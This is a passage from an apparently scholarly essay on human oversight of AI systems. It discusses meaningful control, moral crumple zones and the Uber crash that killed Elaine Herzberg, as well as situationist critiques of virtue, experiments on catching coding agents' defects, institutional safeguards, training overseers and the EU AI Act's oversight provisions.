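A hospital's system at least partly meets the tracking condition if it reorders the queue when doctors decide that some patients need their scans read sooner. This could happen without anyone watching each scan. But a person with a stop button has little control if the system doesn't respond to reasons that matter and she has no time to notice.

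The tracing condition also requires that somebody realises they are responsible, which Sterz and colleagues don't ask for. If the radiologist assumes that the tool's maker answers for its mistakes, and the maker assumes that she does, each may have power and knowledge but neither will feel any need to use them.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio use the tracking condition to argue that control over medical AI requires justice in whose knowledge counts. Philosophers speak of epistemic injustice when someone is wronged as a knower, for example when others give her word too little weight because of prejudice. The argument runs:

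1. Control over medical AI is meaningful only if the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people.
2. Patients are among those people, as are clinicians.
3. Epistemic injustice keeps some of their reasons from reaching the system or the people who run it.
4. So meaningful control requires removing that injustice.
5. The injustice typically depends on social structures of power, so these have to change as well.

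Pozzi and Santoni de Sio illustrate this with an AI system used in pain management. Suppose, with invented details, that such a system rates a patient as likely to misuse painkillers because four doctors have given her prescriptions. She explains that she moved house twice, but her doctor believes the score instead of asking for the records. The patient suffers needless pain, and the doctor misses information that could have been used to correct the system. An overseer who wants to catch errors therefore has a practical reason to listen to the people the system rates.

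The argument depends mostly on its second premise. The ordinary idea of control doesn't imply that patients must share in it, since a prison governor can have firm control of a prison whose inmates have no say. Patients count as relevant because medicine exists for their benefit and they have a right to take part in decisions about their own bodies, which is a strong moral claim. The doctor treats her patient justly if she gives the explanation the weight that the evidence supports. She doesn't have to believe everything she hears, since some patients do misuse painkillers and give plausible explanations, and she can find out more by telephoning one of the four surgeries.

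The last step is harder to apply because a radiologist can't change who commissions medical software, though she can start listening better right away. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio would agree, because they address designers, managers and policymakers as well as clinicians.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system that they had only limited control over fails. Blaming the person protects the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, where attention fell more on the operators' and pilots' errors than on the systems that had made those errors likely.

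An overseer of a dull and reliable system is an obvious candidate. The case for excusing her has four steps:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a lapse only if she had a fair chance to avoid it.
2. Nobody has a fair chance of staying attentive for hours to a system that hardly ever fails.
3. The employer designed the job and could have designed it differently.
4. So when such an overseer's attention lapses, the employer is to blame and she isn't.

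The second step is true of a whole shift, but some lapses are much easier to avoid than others. Suppose, using invented figures, that an operator of a self-driving car who does her best still loses attention for five seconds every hour, and that a danger only she can avert arises once in 1,000 hours. A lapse will coincide with a danger about once in 720,000 hours. She would have to work full-time for about 360 years to expect one such crash, but a company that runs 200 cars for 2,000 hours a year each should expect one roughly every two years. The argument succeeds in this case because the company can foresee the crash and plan for it, whereas she can do little more than she is doing.

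If she instead looks away a third of the time, danger and inattention will coincide once in 3,000 hours, or 240 times as often. The dullness of the job may help to explain her inattention, but it doesn't make it unavoidable.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

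The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and as a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software calculated that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her, too late for any human to respond. Uber also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

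Vasquez had a television show streaming on her phone. The Board found that she had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road and looked up only about a second before impact. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports this. At about 44 miles per hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs around 55 metres to stop, a distance the car covered in just under three seconds.

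The Board named the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures to prevent complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to a weak safety culture. Months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. Its cameras recorded operators, but managers rarely checked the footage. The Board also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and noted that Herzberg was impaired by drugs and had crossed outside a crosswalk.

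In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers had argued that she was only listening to the show and had been looking at work messages on another device.

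If the Board is right about the phone, the argument from unavoidable lapses doesn't excuse her. She had a brake pedal and a view of the road, and the only reason she didn't know in the last few seconds that anyone was there is that she was looking away. Starting a television show was what Holly Smith calls a benighting act, an earlier act that leads to later ignorance. If the operator knew that she shouldn't have been looking at the show, we can blame her even under the strict regress argument. If her lawyers were right that she was checking work messages, she is less to blame, because her employer might have seemed to expect that.

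Her managers may be less to blame than she is under the strict argument. The Board found that Uber hadn't adequately recognised the danger of complacency. Perhaps no manager ever consciously believed that it was wrong to put one person alone in the car, and then none of them would be to blame. But psychologists had published research on the danger for decades, and Uber's managers had the ability and the opportunity to learn about it. The capacitarian view, that they are to blame because they could and should have known, is much more plausible here. Excusing people who never considered a risk also gives companies a reason to avoid considering risks.

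The idea of a moral crumple zone therefore only partly fits this case. Vasquez had real control, so it wasn't a mistake to blame her. But it was unfair that she alone faced criminal punishment for a death that her employer had also made more likely. Uber's managers can deserve a great deal of blame without her deserving any less. The company did settle with members of Herzberg's family and stop its road tests for months.

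Judging who was to blame after Herzberg's death could not help her. A responsible operator, in Williams's sense of the virtue, would have put her phone out of reach before setting off, because she knew the next few hours would be dull. She might also have told her supervisor that one person couldn't safely do the job alone, though an hourly worker takes a risk in saying so. Her managers could have asked whether one person was enough before they took the second operator out of the car.

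## Whether character or circumstances explain good oversight

Uber could have made its test cars safer by finding more responsible operators or by putting a second operator back in each car. An employer who thinks good oversight depends mainly on character will put most effort into choosing and training people, while one who thinks it depends mainly on circumstances will put it into shorter shifts and second reviewers. Situationists hold that circumstances explain behaviour better than stable traits do, and that the traits the first employer looks for are rare or don't exist.

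### The situationist argument

Gilbert Harman and John Doris brought this argument into ethics in the late 1990s, and Doris developed it in *Lack of Character* (2002). It runs roughly as follows:

1. A virtue is a stable trait that leads a person to act well in many different situations, including slightly difficult ones.
2. If most people had such traits, small and morally irrelevant changes in their circumstances would rarely affect whether they acted well.
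3. Experiments show that such changes often have a large effect.
4. So most people don't have virtues of this kind.
5. So we should put more effort into arranging people's circumstances than into improving their character.

John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) sent 40 trainee priests and ministers to give a talk in another building. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway. Five of the eight who had plenty of time offered help, but only one of the ten in a great hurry did. Alice Isen and Paula Levin (1972) reported that 14 of 16 people who had just found a coin in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with one of 25 who had found nothing.

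Doris also drew on a 1920s study of schoolchildren by Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May. A child who cheated on one kind of test was only slightly more likely to cheat on another, with an average correlation of about 0.23. Harman concluded that there may be no character traits at all, while Doris concluded only that people lack the broad traits that virtue ethics describes.

Mark Alfano extended the challenge to intellectual virtues in 2012. He argued that three claims can't all be true: that most people know a great deal, that knowledge has to come from responsibilist virtues such as open-mindedness, and that most people lack those virtues because trivial things such as mood affect how they think. He gave up the claim about where knowledge comes from. The challenge to intellectual courage comes from Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which participants judged which of three lines matched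 a fourth in length. When everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer, participants repeated it about a third of the time.

If situationists are right, an employer who sees a radiologist work diligently on a quiet morning learns little about how she will read scans at the end of a busy shift.

### Virtues that are rare, repeated or local

Defenders of virtue theory reply that virtue was always supposed to be rare. Aristotle didn't think most people were virtuous, and one hurried student did stop. This protects the theory, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to find an overseer for every night of the year and can't tell in advance which people are virtuous.

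Another reply is that traits show themselves over many occasions. If behaviour on one occasion correlates with behaviour on another at r, then averages over n occasions correlate at

nr/(1 + (n − 1)r).

If single tests of honesty correlate at 0.23, as Hartshorne and May found, averages over 25 tests correlate at about 0.88. A child's honesty on one test is hard to predict, but the average over many tests is fairly stable. An overseer makes thousands of decisions, so her employer has good reason to care about her average. But if she misses a patient's bleed, the family cares about that one decision, which is much harder to predict from her average.

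Virtues may also be local. Doris accepts that someone can be dependably brave in one kind of situation, such as storms at sea, without being brave in general. This seems enough for many jobs. A hospital needs a radiologist who is careful with its haemorrhage tool, whether or not she is careful elsewhere. But it is hard to say how local a virtue is, and it can be too narrow for the job. The developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully approved its actions without a close look. A radiologist's care would also be too narrow if it lapsed whenever the department got busy, because patients need it most then.

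Some of the experiments have also held up badly. Two teams repeated the phone-booth study in the 1970s and found no effect. The study of trainee priests compared small groups, of eight and ten people. Critics later found evidence that the organisers of the Stanford prison experiment, which Doris also discussed, had coached the guards to be harsh. Other results have held up better. In 2023 a Swiss team reported a rate of conformity similar to Asch's, and a partial repeat of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in 2009 produced a rate of obedience similar to the original.

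The results that survived mostly involve strong pressure from an authority or a unanimous group. That weakens the third premise, because it is less surprising, and less damning, for good people to give way to strong pressure than for their behaviour to depend on finding a coin. But it does little to weaken the practical conclusion for overseers, whose circumstances are rarely trivial. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists reliable systems, competing tasks and the end of a shift among the conditions in which people are least likely to catch errors.

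### Catching two hidden defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the best available test of the same people in different conditions. The researchers asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. The researchers had explained that the checks covered only basic functions, so there was a reason to look further. Participants caught and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome.

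The correlation between catching one defect and catching the other is only about 0.11, whereas the same people should have caught both if catching defects were a strong and stable trait. The published totals imply that, of the 35 people with two recorded outcomes, six caught both defects, 13 missed both and 16 caught only one. If all 35 had been equally able and differed only by luck, we would expect about five to catch both, 12 to miss both and 18 to catch one.

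This is weaker evidence for situationism than it looks, because with 35 people the true correlation could easily be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.4. The two tasks also differed in difficulty, which would hide some of the consistency. And a low correlation is compatible with real differences between people, by the same arithmetic as for the children's honesty. If 0.11 is right, an employer would learn almost nothing from one or two tests about who is the better overseer, and would need to test each person on about 33 hidden defects before the scores were stable enough to rank people (a correlation of 0.8 between one set of tests and another).

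Asking people how careful they are doesn't seem to be a good way to identify careful overseers. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* presents a questionnaire meant to measure how prone a person is to complacency. But Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not spend longer on the tasks or run the code more often. The ratings were informative only for comparing a person with herself. When someone felt more thorough than usual, she had generally spent more time and was more likely to have caught the defect. An overseer's remark that she rushed today's scans therefore deserves more attention than her statement at a job interview that she is careful.

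### Stable differences between people

Larger studies do find that some people work better with AI than others. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions with and without an AI system. After allowing for the difficulty of the questions, they estimated each person's ability to solve problems alone separately from their ability to solve them with AI. People who were better at working out what others know and adapting to it did better with AI, but no better alone. According to Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*, some participants asked the chatbot to help with "this question" without telling it what the question was.

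Taking the AI's perspective helped mainly because better requests produce better answers, which is different from noticing that an answer is wrong. But it could also help an overseer. For example, an engineer who considers what the agent has been told may realise that nobody has told it the database is in live use. The ability is also not entirely a fixed trait, since Riedl and Weidmann found that the quality of the AI's responses varied with moment-to-moment changes in a person's perspective-taking.

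Ikram, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Principal Trait Analysis*, looked for such differences in real work. They used language models to identify recurring habits in 2,774 sessions between professional developers and coding agents, and then to score each session on those habits. The developers' earlier success explained about 6% of the variation in how well a session went, and adding ten habits raised this to about 10%. Habits the model found without guidance added more explanatory power than habits based on theories of good practice, including theories about checking an agent's work. In a second dataset, from students, habits helped predict exam results in one semester but not clearly in the next, so their predictive value may not carry over from one setting to another.

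Research on personality provides even less evidence about oversight. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *How Developer Personality Shapes the Use of AI Coding Assistants*, found twelve studies that linked personality to people's views of AI tools based on language models, but none were about software development. In their own survey, more agreeable developers reported worse experiences with AI at work in the first round, which had 29 respondents, but better ones in the second, which had 11. Samples this small can easily produce opposite results by chance. Developers who like their coding assistants may also be bad at catching the assistants' mistakes.

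Conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised and dutiful, would be the obvious trait to select for. In a large 1991 review, Murray Barrick and Michael Mount found that it correlated with job performance at about 0.2 across many occupations. At that strength, someone from the more conscientious half of the staff has about a 56% chance of being in the better-performing half. This is useful when hiring hundreds of people but is little help in judging one candidate. The result also concerns jobs in general, and a conscientious person who misjudges what they see can do harm, as the diligent senior radiologist did.

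A general tendency to trust seems no more useful. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which this tendency didn't predict how far people relied on AI. Cognitive style may affect how much people benefit from help. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues made people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion, and those who enjoy demanding thought benefited most. Changing people's circumstances may therefore be less helpful to those who enjoy such thought less, who may be the ones who most need help.

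### Comparing people with conditions

The study of hidden defects allows a rough comparison between skill and circumstances, because the same people worked under different conditions.

| What differed | Share of hidden defects caught |
|---|---|
| Programming skill: beginners and advanced programmers | 17% and 57% |
| The task: hardest and easiest | 8% and 75% |
| Timing: one correct task after a visible failure, and straight after one | 9% and 50% |
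| Round: first and second | 28% and 51% |

Circumstances appear to matter at least as much as skill. But several of these groups are tiny, with only six beginners and seven advanced participants, and the 9% is one defect in 11. Dissanayake and colleagues also found no overall difference between defects that came before a visible failure and those that came after one. The gain in the second round may come from practice or from the results participants saw after the first round, and practice changes the person as well as the conditions.

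A deeper weakness of the comparison is that how much a factor seems to matter depends on how much it varies in the study. The researchers chose six tasks of very different difficulty and recruited fairly similar people, aged 19 to 35, who all knew some Python. If they had included people who had never programmed, skill would have seemed far more important. In a hospital where every radiologist works the same shifts with the same tool, nearly all the differences between overseers must come from the people themselves, but shorter shifts could still halve the number of bleeds they miss.

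Psychologists have also tended to describe the effects of circumstances and personality in different units, which makes circumstances look more powerful. They might report that 63% of people helped in one condition of an experiment and 10% in another, but report the result of a personality study as a correlation of 0.3. In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of several famous experiments, including Milgram's and the one with trainee priests, into correlations. These were between about 0.36 and 0.42, only slightly higher than the best ones for personality.

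Incentives are harder to compare. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers did a task with help from an AI system that was right 85% of the time, more often than any worker alone. Every worker improved after seeing its recommendations. But when the experimenters made workers' reliance on the AI visible, the number who outperformed it fell by a quarter. Those workers could use good advice but presumably didn't want to look as if they needed it. An employer who judged them by their results would underestimate their ability. Accountability can also help, as the flight experiments showed, but those experiments counted different mistakes, so one can't simply rank the results.

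The evidence supports a modest version of situationism. An employer can predict that an overseer will miss more than usual if she has been working for six hours on a system that rarely fails, but can't predict much about her next decision from knowing only that she is conscientious. Skill at the underlying task is the best-supported personal quality. There is almost no evidence about humility, courage or integrity in overseers, so it is unclear whether they make a difference.

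### Green's case against relying on overseers

In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. These policies treat a risky algorithm as acceptable because a person will catch its mistakes.
2. People are mostly unable to do this.
3. So the policies give a false sense of security and allow governments to use algorithms they otherwise couldn't justify.
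4. So a public body should have to show that its form of oversight works before it uses the algorithm.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, reports the reasons for the second step. People rely on algorithms too much in some cases and too little in others, and they judge the accuracy of predictions badly. Organisations also tend to introduce a system where it already outperforms people, so overseers have to correct a system that is better at the task than they are. Green doubts that more training would close that gap.

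The second step is too strong as a general claim. The clinicians in the knee study oversaw their tool well, and results in the meta-analysis varied widely between experiments, so the answer seems to depend on the task. But Green's fourth step doesn't depend on the general claim. If oversight works only some of the time, a public body has even more reason to test its own overseers. Choosing a standard for those tests is harder, because everyone can agree that a missed bleed is an error, but, as Laux points out, people disagree about what counts as a fair decision on a welfare claim.

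### Institutionalised distrust

Laux proposes to design oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. He takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust a democracy because it has distrust built into it. Voters can remove their leaders, and courts can overrule them. Laux adapts this to AI in six principles, written mainly for public bodies:

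- **Justification:** the body gives its reasons for using the system and shows that its overseers are competent, ideally by testing them.
- **Periodic mandates:** outside auditors serve limited terms, so that they don't come to depend on the company they audit.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide together, so that one person's bias or self-interest matters less.
- **Limited powers:** oversight bodies check one another, and none can take over all the decisions.
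- **Accountability:** people harmed by bad oversight can complain, appeal or go to court.
- **Transparency:** the body publishes how its oversight works and how well its overseers perform.

The principles can conflict. Rotating auditors out after two years leaves less time for the company to capture them, but also less time for them to learn how its system fails. Laux expects the principles to improve incentives more reliably than competence, and rotation may reduce competence.

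He also criticises a rule in the draft AI Act that at least two people must confirm a match made by certain biometric identification systems. He argues that two people are almost always too few to gain accuracy by combining their judgements, so the law should add a third. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If both have to confirm, they let through only 1% of false matches but reject 19% of true ones. Three people who decide by majority get 2.8% of each kind wrong. The third person makes the group more accurate overall, but two are better if the main aim is to avoid identifying an innocent person, which is a sensible aim for a police force.

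People still have to run these arrangements. An official who reads the test results must look at false overrides as well as the errors caught. A court that hears an appeal has to understand what the overseer could have known. Anyone who turns to these arrangements because they distrust individual overseers is therefore relying on other people, whom they could distrust for the same reasons.

This doesn't make the proposal circular, because some people judge in better conditions than others. A manager deciding how long shifts should be has weeks, a year of data and colleagues to consult, while the radiologist has a few minutes and a queue. It makes sense to move decisions to where people make them well. The philosopher Neil Levy, whose chapter Alfano and colleagues summarise, comes close to this view. He thinks the environment is often the best place to intervene, and that intellectual virtues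 matter mainly because they help bring about good environments. On his view, a hospital may need diligence and humility more in the manager who designs the radiologist's job than in the radiologist.

That seems right for foreseeable problems, but less so for new ones. No manager had planned for a contributor with several invented identities, and the open-source maintainer had to recognise the danger alone. Institutions and character also affect each other. Ian James Kidd, in the same volume, describes how repeated contact with bad environments can corrupt a person's intellectual character. If so, staff in an office that punishes every false alarm will probably stop looking for errors, even if they were careful when hired.

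### When a team has a virtue its members lack

Most philosophers attribute virtues to individuals. Jarczewski and Riggs note that Reza Lahroodi and Orestis Palermos have explored whether groups can have them too, and call this one of the most radical ways to make the theory of epistemic virtue social. Reliabilists can accept group virtues fairly easily, since a team can be reliable when none of its members is. It is harder for responsibilists, who require good motives, because a team has no motives apart from those of its members. But a team can have rules that make it behave as if it cared, such as a rule that nobody may close a query until someone has answered it.

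Suppose a department has two stubborn engineers, one who thinks coding agents are dangerous and one who thinks they are nearly always right. The department asks both to write down the best evidence about each disputed change, and a third engineer decides after reading what they wrote. Together the three engineers now consider both sides of every dispute, although two of them would never do so alone. This works only if the third engineer can tell good evidence from bad, so the arrangement needs good judgement from one person instead of three.

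Protecting dissent can do something similar for courage. In a version of Asch's experiment, people made about a quarter as many conforming errors when one other person gave the right answer. A timid radiologist who would never contradict her department alone may do so after a colleague does. A hospital can make this more likely by collecting written opinions before anyone talks. Appointing someone to argue the opposite case is probably less effective, because Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a sincere dissenter improved people's thinking more than an assigned one did.

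Able people can also form a bad team. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 90% of errors. If a hospital adds an equally good second reviewer, and their misses are independent, the two should catch 99%. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and so catches only 60%, together they catch 84%, less than either would catch alone. This is one reason to count coordination as part of overseers' capability, as Gaube and colleagues do.

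Teams also fail when each member knows something different. One engineer knows that an agent has access to the customer database, another knows that its activity log stopped overnight, and a third knows that nobody made a backup. None of these facts would alarm someone who didn't know the other two. Groups are bad at putting such facts together because they tend to discuss what everybody already knows. In a 2012 review of 65 studies, Li Lu and colleagues found that groups were about eight times less likely to find the best answer when the decisive information was divided among members than when everyone had all of it.

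Meta, which owns Facebook, had a failure of this kind. Its automated system kept removing a cartoon about police violence in Colombia because a reviewer had wrongly added the image to a bank of banned content. According to Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about its decisions, 215 users appealed and 98% of them won. The appeal decisions were therefore nearly always right, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank, and the system went on removing it, until the case reached the Board in 2022. Laux mentions the case as an example of layered oversight, in which one body reviews another's decisions. The Board's review did work, but a rule that several successful appeals about one image trigger a review of the bank would have worked much sooner.

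It can be hard to tell whether a team's good record is due to the team or to one of its members. If a department notices patterns in its tool's errors only because one radiologist keeps a private list, the virtue is hers, and the department loses it when she retires. But if someone new takes over the list and the department still notices the patterns, it has a virtue of its own.

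## How training and practice develop these capacities

An employer who can't hire good overseers has to train them. When the radiologist who keeps the private list retires, someone else will have to learn to notice what she noticed. Philosophers since Aristotle have thought that people acquire virtues through practice, though practice can also make people worse.

### Habit, skill and reasons

In Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compares acquiring a virtue of character to learning a craft. People become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre, and they become just by acting justly, a process philosophers call habituation. Aristotle adds that playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones. Similarly, a radiologist who glances at 200 scans a week is practising hasty reading. Intellectual virtues, by contrast, he thinks come mostly from teaching, and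 take time and experience.

Julia Annas, in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), argues that a virtue is like a practical skill rather than a routine. Someone who drives the same route to work every day eventually stops thinking about it, whereas a fluent pianist keeps responding to the music. Annas thinks a learner has to understand why the teacher acts as she does and want to improve. On this view, a trainee who copies every override his senior colleague makes hasn't yet learned to oversee. He has to find out what she saw in each scan so that he can recognise it in scans she has never read.

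Matt Stichter's *The Skillfulness of Virtue* (2018) draws on psychological research which finds that experts improve by working on what they can't yet do, checking their progress and changing their approach when it fails. Stichter has also questioned Annas's requirement that a skilled person be able to explain her reasons, because many experts can't. He seems right about catching errors, since a radiologist who spots nearly every faint bleed is useful even if she can't say how. But she still needs to explain her reasons to convince surgeons and teach her successor.

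The indifferent senior radiologist is a problem for both accounts because she has the skill but often doesn't use it. Annas and Stichter can reply that a virtuous person must also be committed to the skill's aim. That answers the philosophical objection, but it means an employer can improve someone's skill through training without making her any less indifferent.

### What practice has to supply

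If virtue is like a skill, an overseer needs varied cases, prompt feedback and an explanation of what she got wrong. Stephen Casner and colleagues showed why variety matters in 2013, when they tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that pilots regularly rehearse. The pilots responded well when each emergency came in the familiar way, but less well and much less consistently when it came unexpectedly. They had often practised the response but had hardly practised recognising when it was needed. An engineer who rehearses stopping an AI agent on the first Monday of every month may likewise get little practice at recognising when to stop one.

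Explanations help a learner with cases she hasn't seen. If a trainee reading scans hears only that a bleed she reported was a false alarm, she may become more reluctant to report bleeds in general. If someone explains that the patch she saw was too bright for fresh blood and was probably calcium, she can apply this to the next scan.

Overseers rarely get the good feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for intuition, and the feedback they do get can be one-sided. Suppose a tool misreads 20 scans in 1,000, and a radiologist corrects 12 of them but wrongly overrides 10 correct readings. The number of wrong results falls from 20 to 18. Colleagues look into all 22 of her overrides, but only one in ten of the errors she missed comes to light. She therefore learns of all ten false overrides but, on average, less than one of the eight missed errors. If she learns from this feedback,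 she will override less, even if missed errors do far more harm than false overrides. Years of practice would then make her a worse overseer, even though she responded sensibly to everything she heard.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

European law leaves employers to work out most of this themselves. Three provisions of the AI Act concern what overseers should know and be able to do. In the Act, a system's provider is the organisation that develops it, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it.

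| Provision | Who has the duty | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy | Since 2 February 2025, and in its present wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14(4) | Providers of high-risk systems | Supply the system so that overseers can understand and monitor it, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
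| Article 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The later dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The 2027 date applies to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and the 2028 date applies to products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives medical devices as an example of these products, so the hospital's haemorrhage tool would probably fall under the 2028 date. A system already in use by the relevant date is generally exempt from these duties unless its design then changes significantly. A coding agent used for ordinary software is probably not high-risk, in which case only Article 4 applies to the engineer's employer.

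The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, as the old and new wording in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Organisations previously had to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" as best they could. Now they need only support its development, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a specific level. The Omnibus's stated reason is that strict obligations didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms in *AI literacy* that the Act prescribes no standard course or certificate. It recommends that organisations document their training, because a lack of literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care if someone comes to harm. However, a record of attendance doesn't show that an engineer can spot a dangerous command.

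The law is more demanding for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what providers must enable overseers to do, from detecting anomalies to using a stop button. But for over-reliance, it requires only that providers enable overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how hard it is to enforce a duty of awareness, and argues that placing this duty on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Awareness may also achieve little, since the clinicians interviewed after the knee study knew that their tool made mistakes but denied that it had misled them.

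Overseers can also learn only what others are able to tell them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes recruitment systems built on another company's language model. The system's provider may lack technical information about that model, which makes it harder for the deployer to oversee the system.

The European Commission's *Article 26* comes closest to requiring good overseers, since they must have "the necessary competence, training and authority". It doesn't specify how to establish that a person is competent. According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, organisations in practice point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough, although a chart can show only that a radiologist has authority, not that she can tell when the tool is wrong.

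No single exam could suit both a recruiter and a radiologist, so there is good reason not to write one into the law. But the law could have required each deployer to choose a test, record the results and show them to the regulator. Laux similarly asks public bodies to show that their overseers are competent.

### Practising with a system that fails

In 2008, J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested a promising form of training on 24 people learning to run a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. During training, half of them saw the aid make wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could. Confirming a diagnosis required looking at certain readings, and the researchers recorded how many of these each person checked. Those who had seen the aid fail checked more, though many still checked fewer than they should have. With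 so few people, the experiment tested how much they checked better than how often they followed bad advice.

People can learn a narrow lesson from a failure. In 2016 Juergen Sauer, Alain Chavaillaz and David Wastell trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar simulation. One group's aid worked perfectly, another's missed faults, and another's detected faults but misdiagnosed them. A week later, everyone faced both kinds of failure. People who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Perhaps they had learned that the aid could miss faults but that its diagnoses were sound. The groups trusted the aid to different degrees after training, but these differences disappeared during the test.

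An employer should show overseers every kind of failure it knows about, and repeat the training after an update to the AI tool. A radiologist who has practised only on bleeds that the tool missed may be no better prepared for calcium deposits that it marks as blood.

Explaining automation bias to people seems to help with some errors. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow a flight aid's wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events the aid didn't flag. This result is probably the best available guide to what the awareness required by Article 14 can achieve. Parasuraman and Manzey's review concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. The experiments are compatible with that conclusion, but a training course can still be worthwhile if it prevents a third of the errors.

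Short refresher sessions may also help with rare errors. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that several ways of getting people to report more rare targets had failed, but that interrupting the search with brief periods of common targets and immediate feedback worked. People then kept a better threshold for reporting targets when they went back to searching for rare ones without feedback. A radiologist might do the same, without any change to her character, by spending perhaps ten minutes before a shift on 20 practice scans, half of them misread by the tool.

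Failure training could make overseers too suspicious, because a course full of wrong outputs gives a poor idea of how often the system is wrong. Researchers have mostly counted how often people checked the aid or followed its wrong advice, and have given much less attention to how much correct advice they rejected. Trainers can reduce the risk by including plenty of correct outputs and stating the system's real error rate. The clinicians in the knee study learned beforehand how reliable their tool was, and they rarely overrode it when it was right. But they all had the same briefing, so the study can't show how much the briefing contributed.

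### Training in probability

An overseer also has to judge how likely an output is to be wrong, and researchers have tested training for this. Starting in 2011, an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events, such as whether a country would leave the eurozone by a certain date. Barbara Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned some of their volunteers to a short course in probability. The course taught them to start with how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, and watch for common biases.

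Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that the course made forecasts more accurate. Forecasters became better calibrated, and better at giving high probabilities to events that happened and low ones to events that didn't. Overseers need the second skill more. Working in teams also helped.

In 2016, Welton Chang and colleagues analysed four years of the tournament. The course took less than an hour and improved Brier scores, the squared-error measure used in the debate experiments, by 6% to 11% in each year. This gain is modest. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance to something that then happens scores 0.09. A 10% improvement would lower that to 0.081, the score for a forecast of about 71.5%. Practice also improved accuracy, separately from the course.

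Parts of the course suit overseers well. An engineer can start with how often an agent's changes to a database have gone wrong before, rather than how convincing its explanation sounds. But the forecasters were volunteers with days to think, and they eventually found out the answer to every question. An engineer with 60 changes to review may learn the method but not have time to use it. He would also need to score his own judgements, for example by writing down the chance that a change is faulty before the tests run and comparing his estimates with the results each month.

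### Moral exercises

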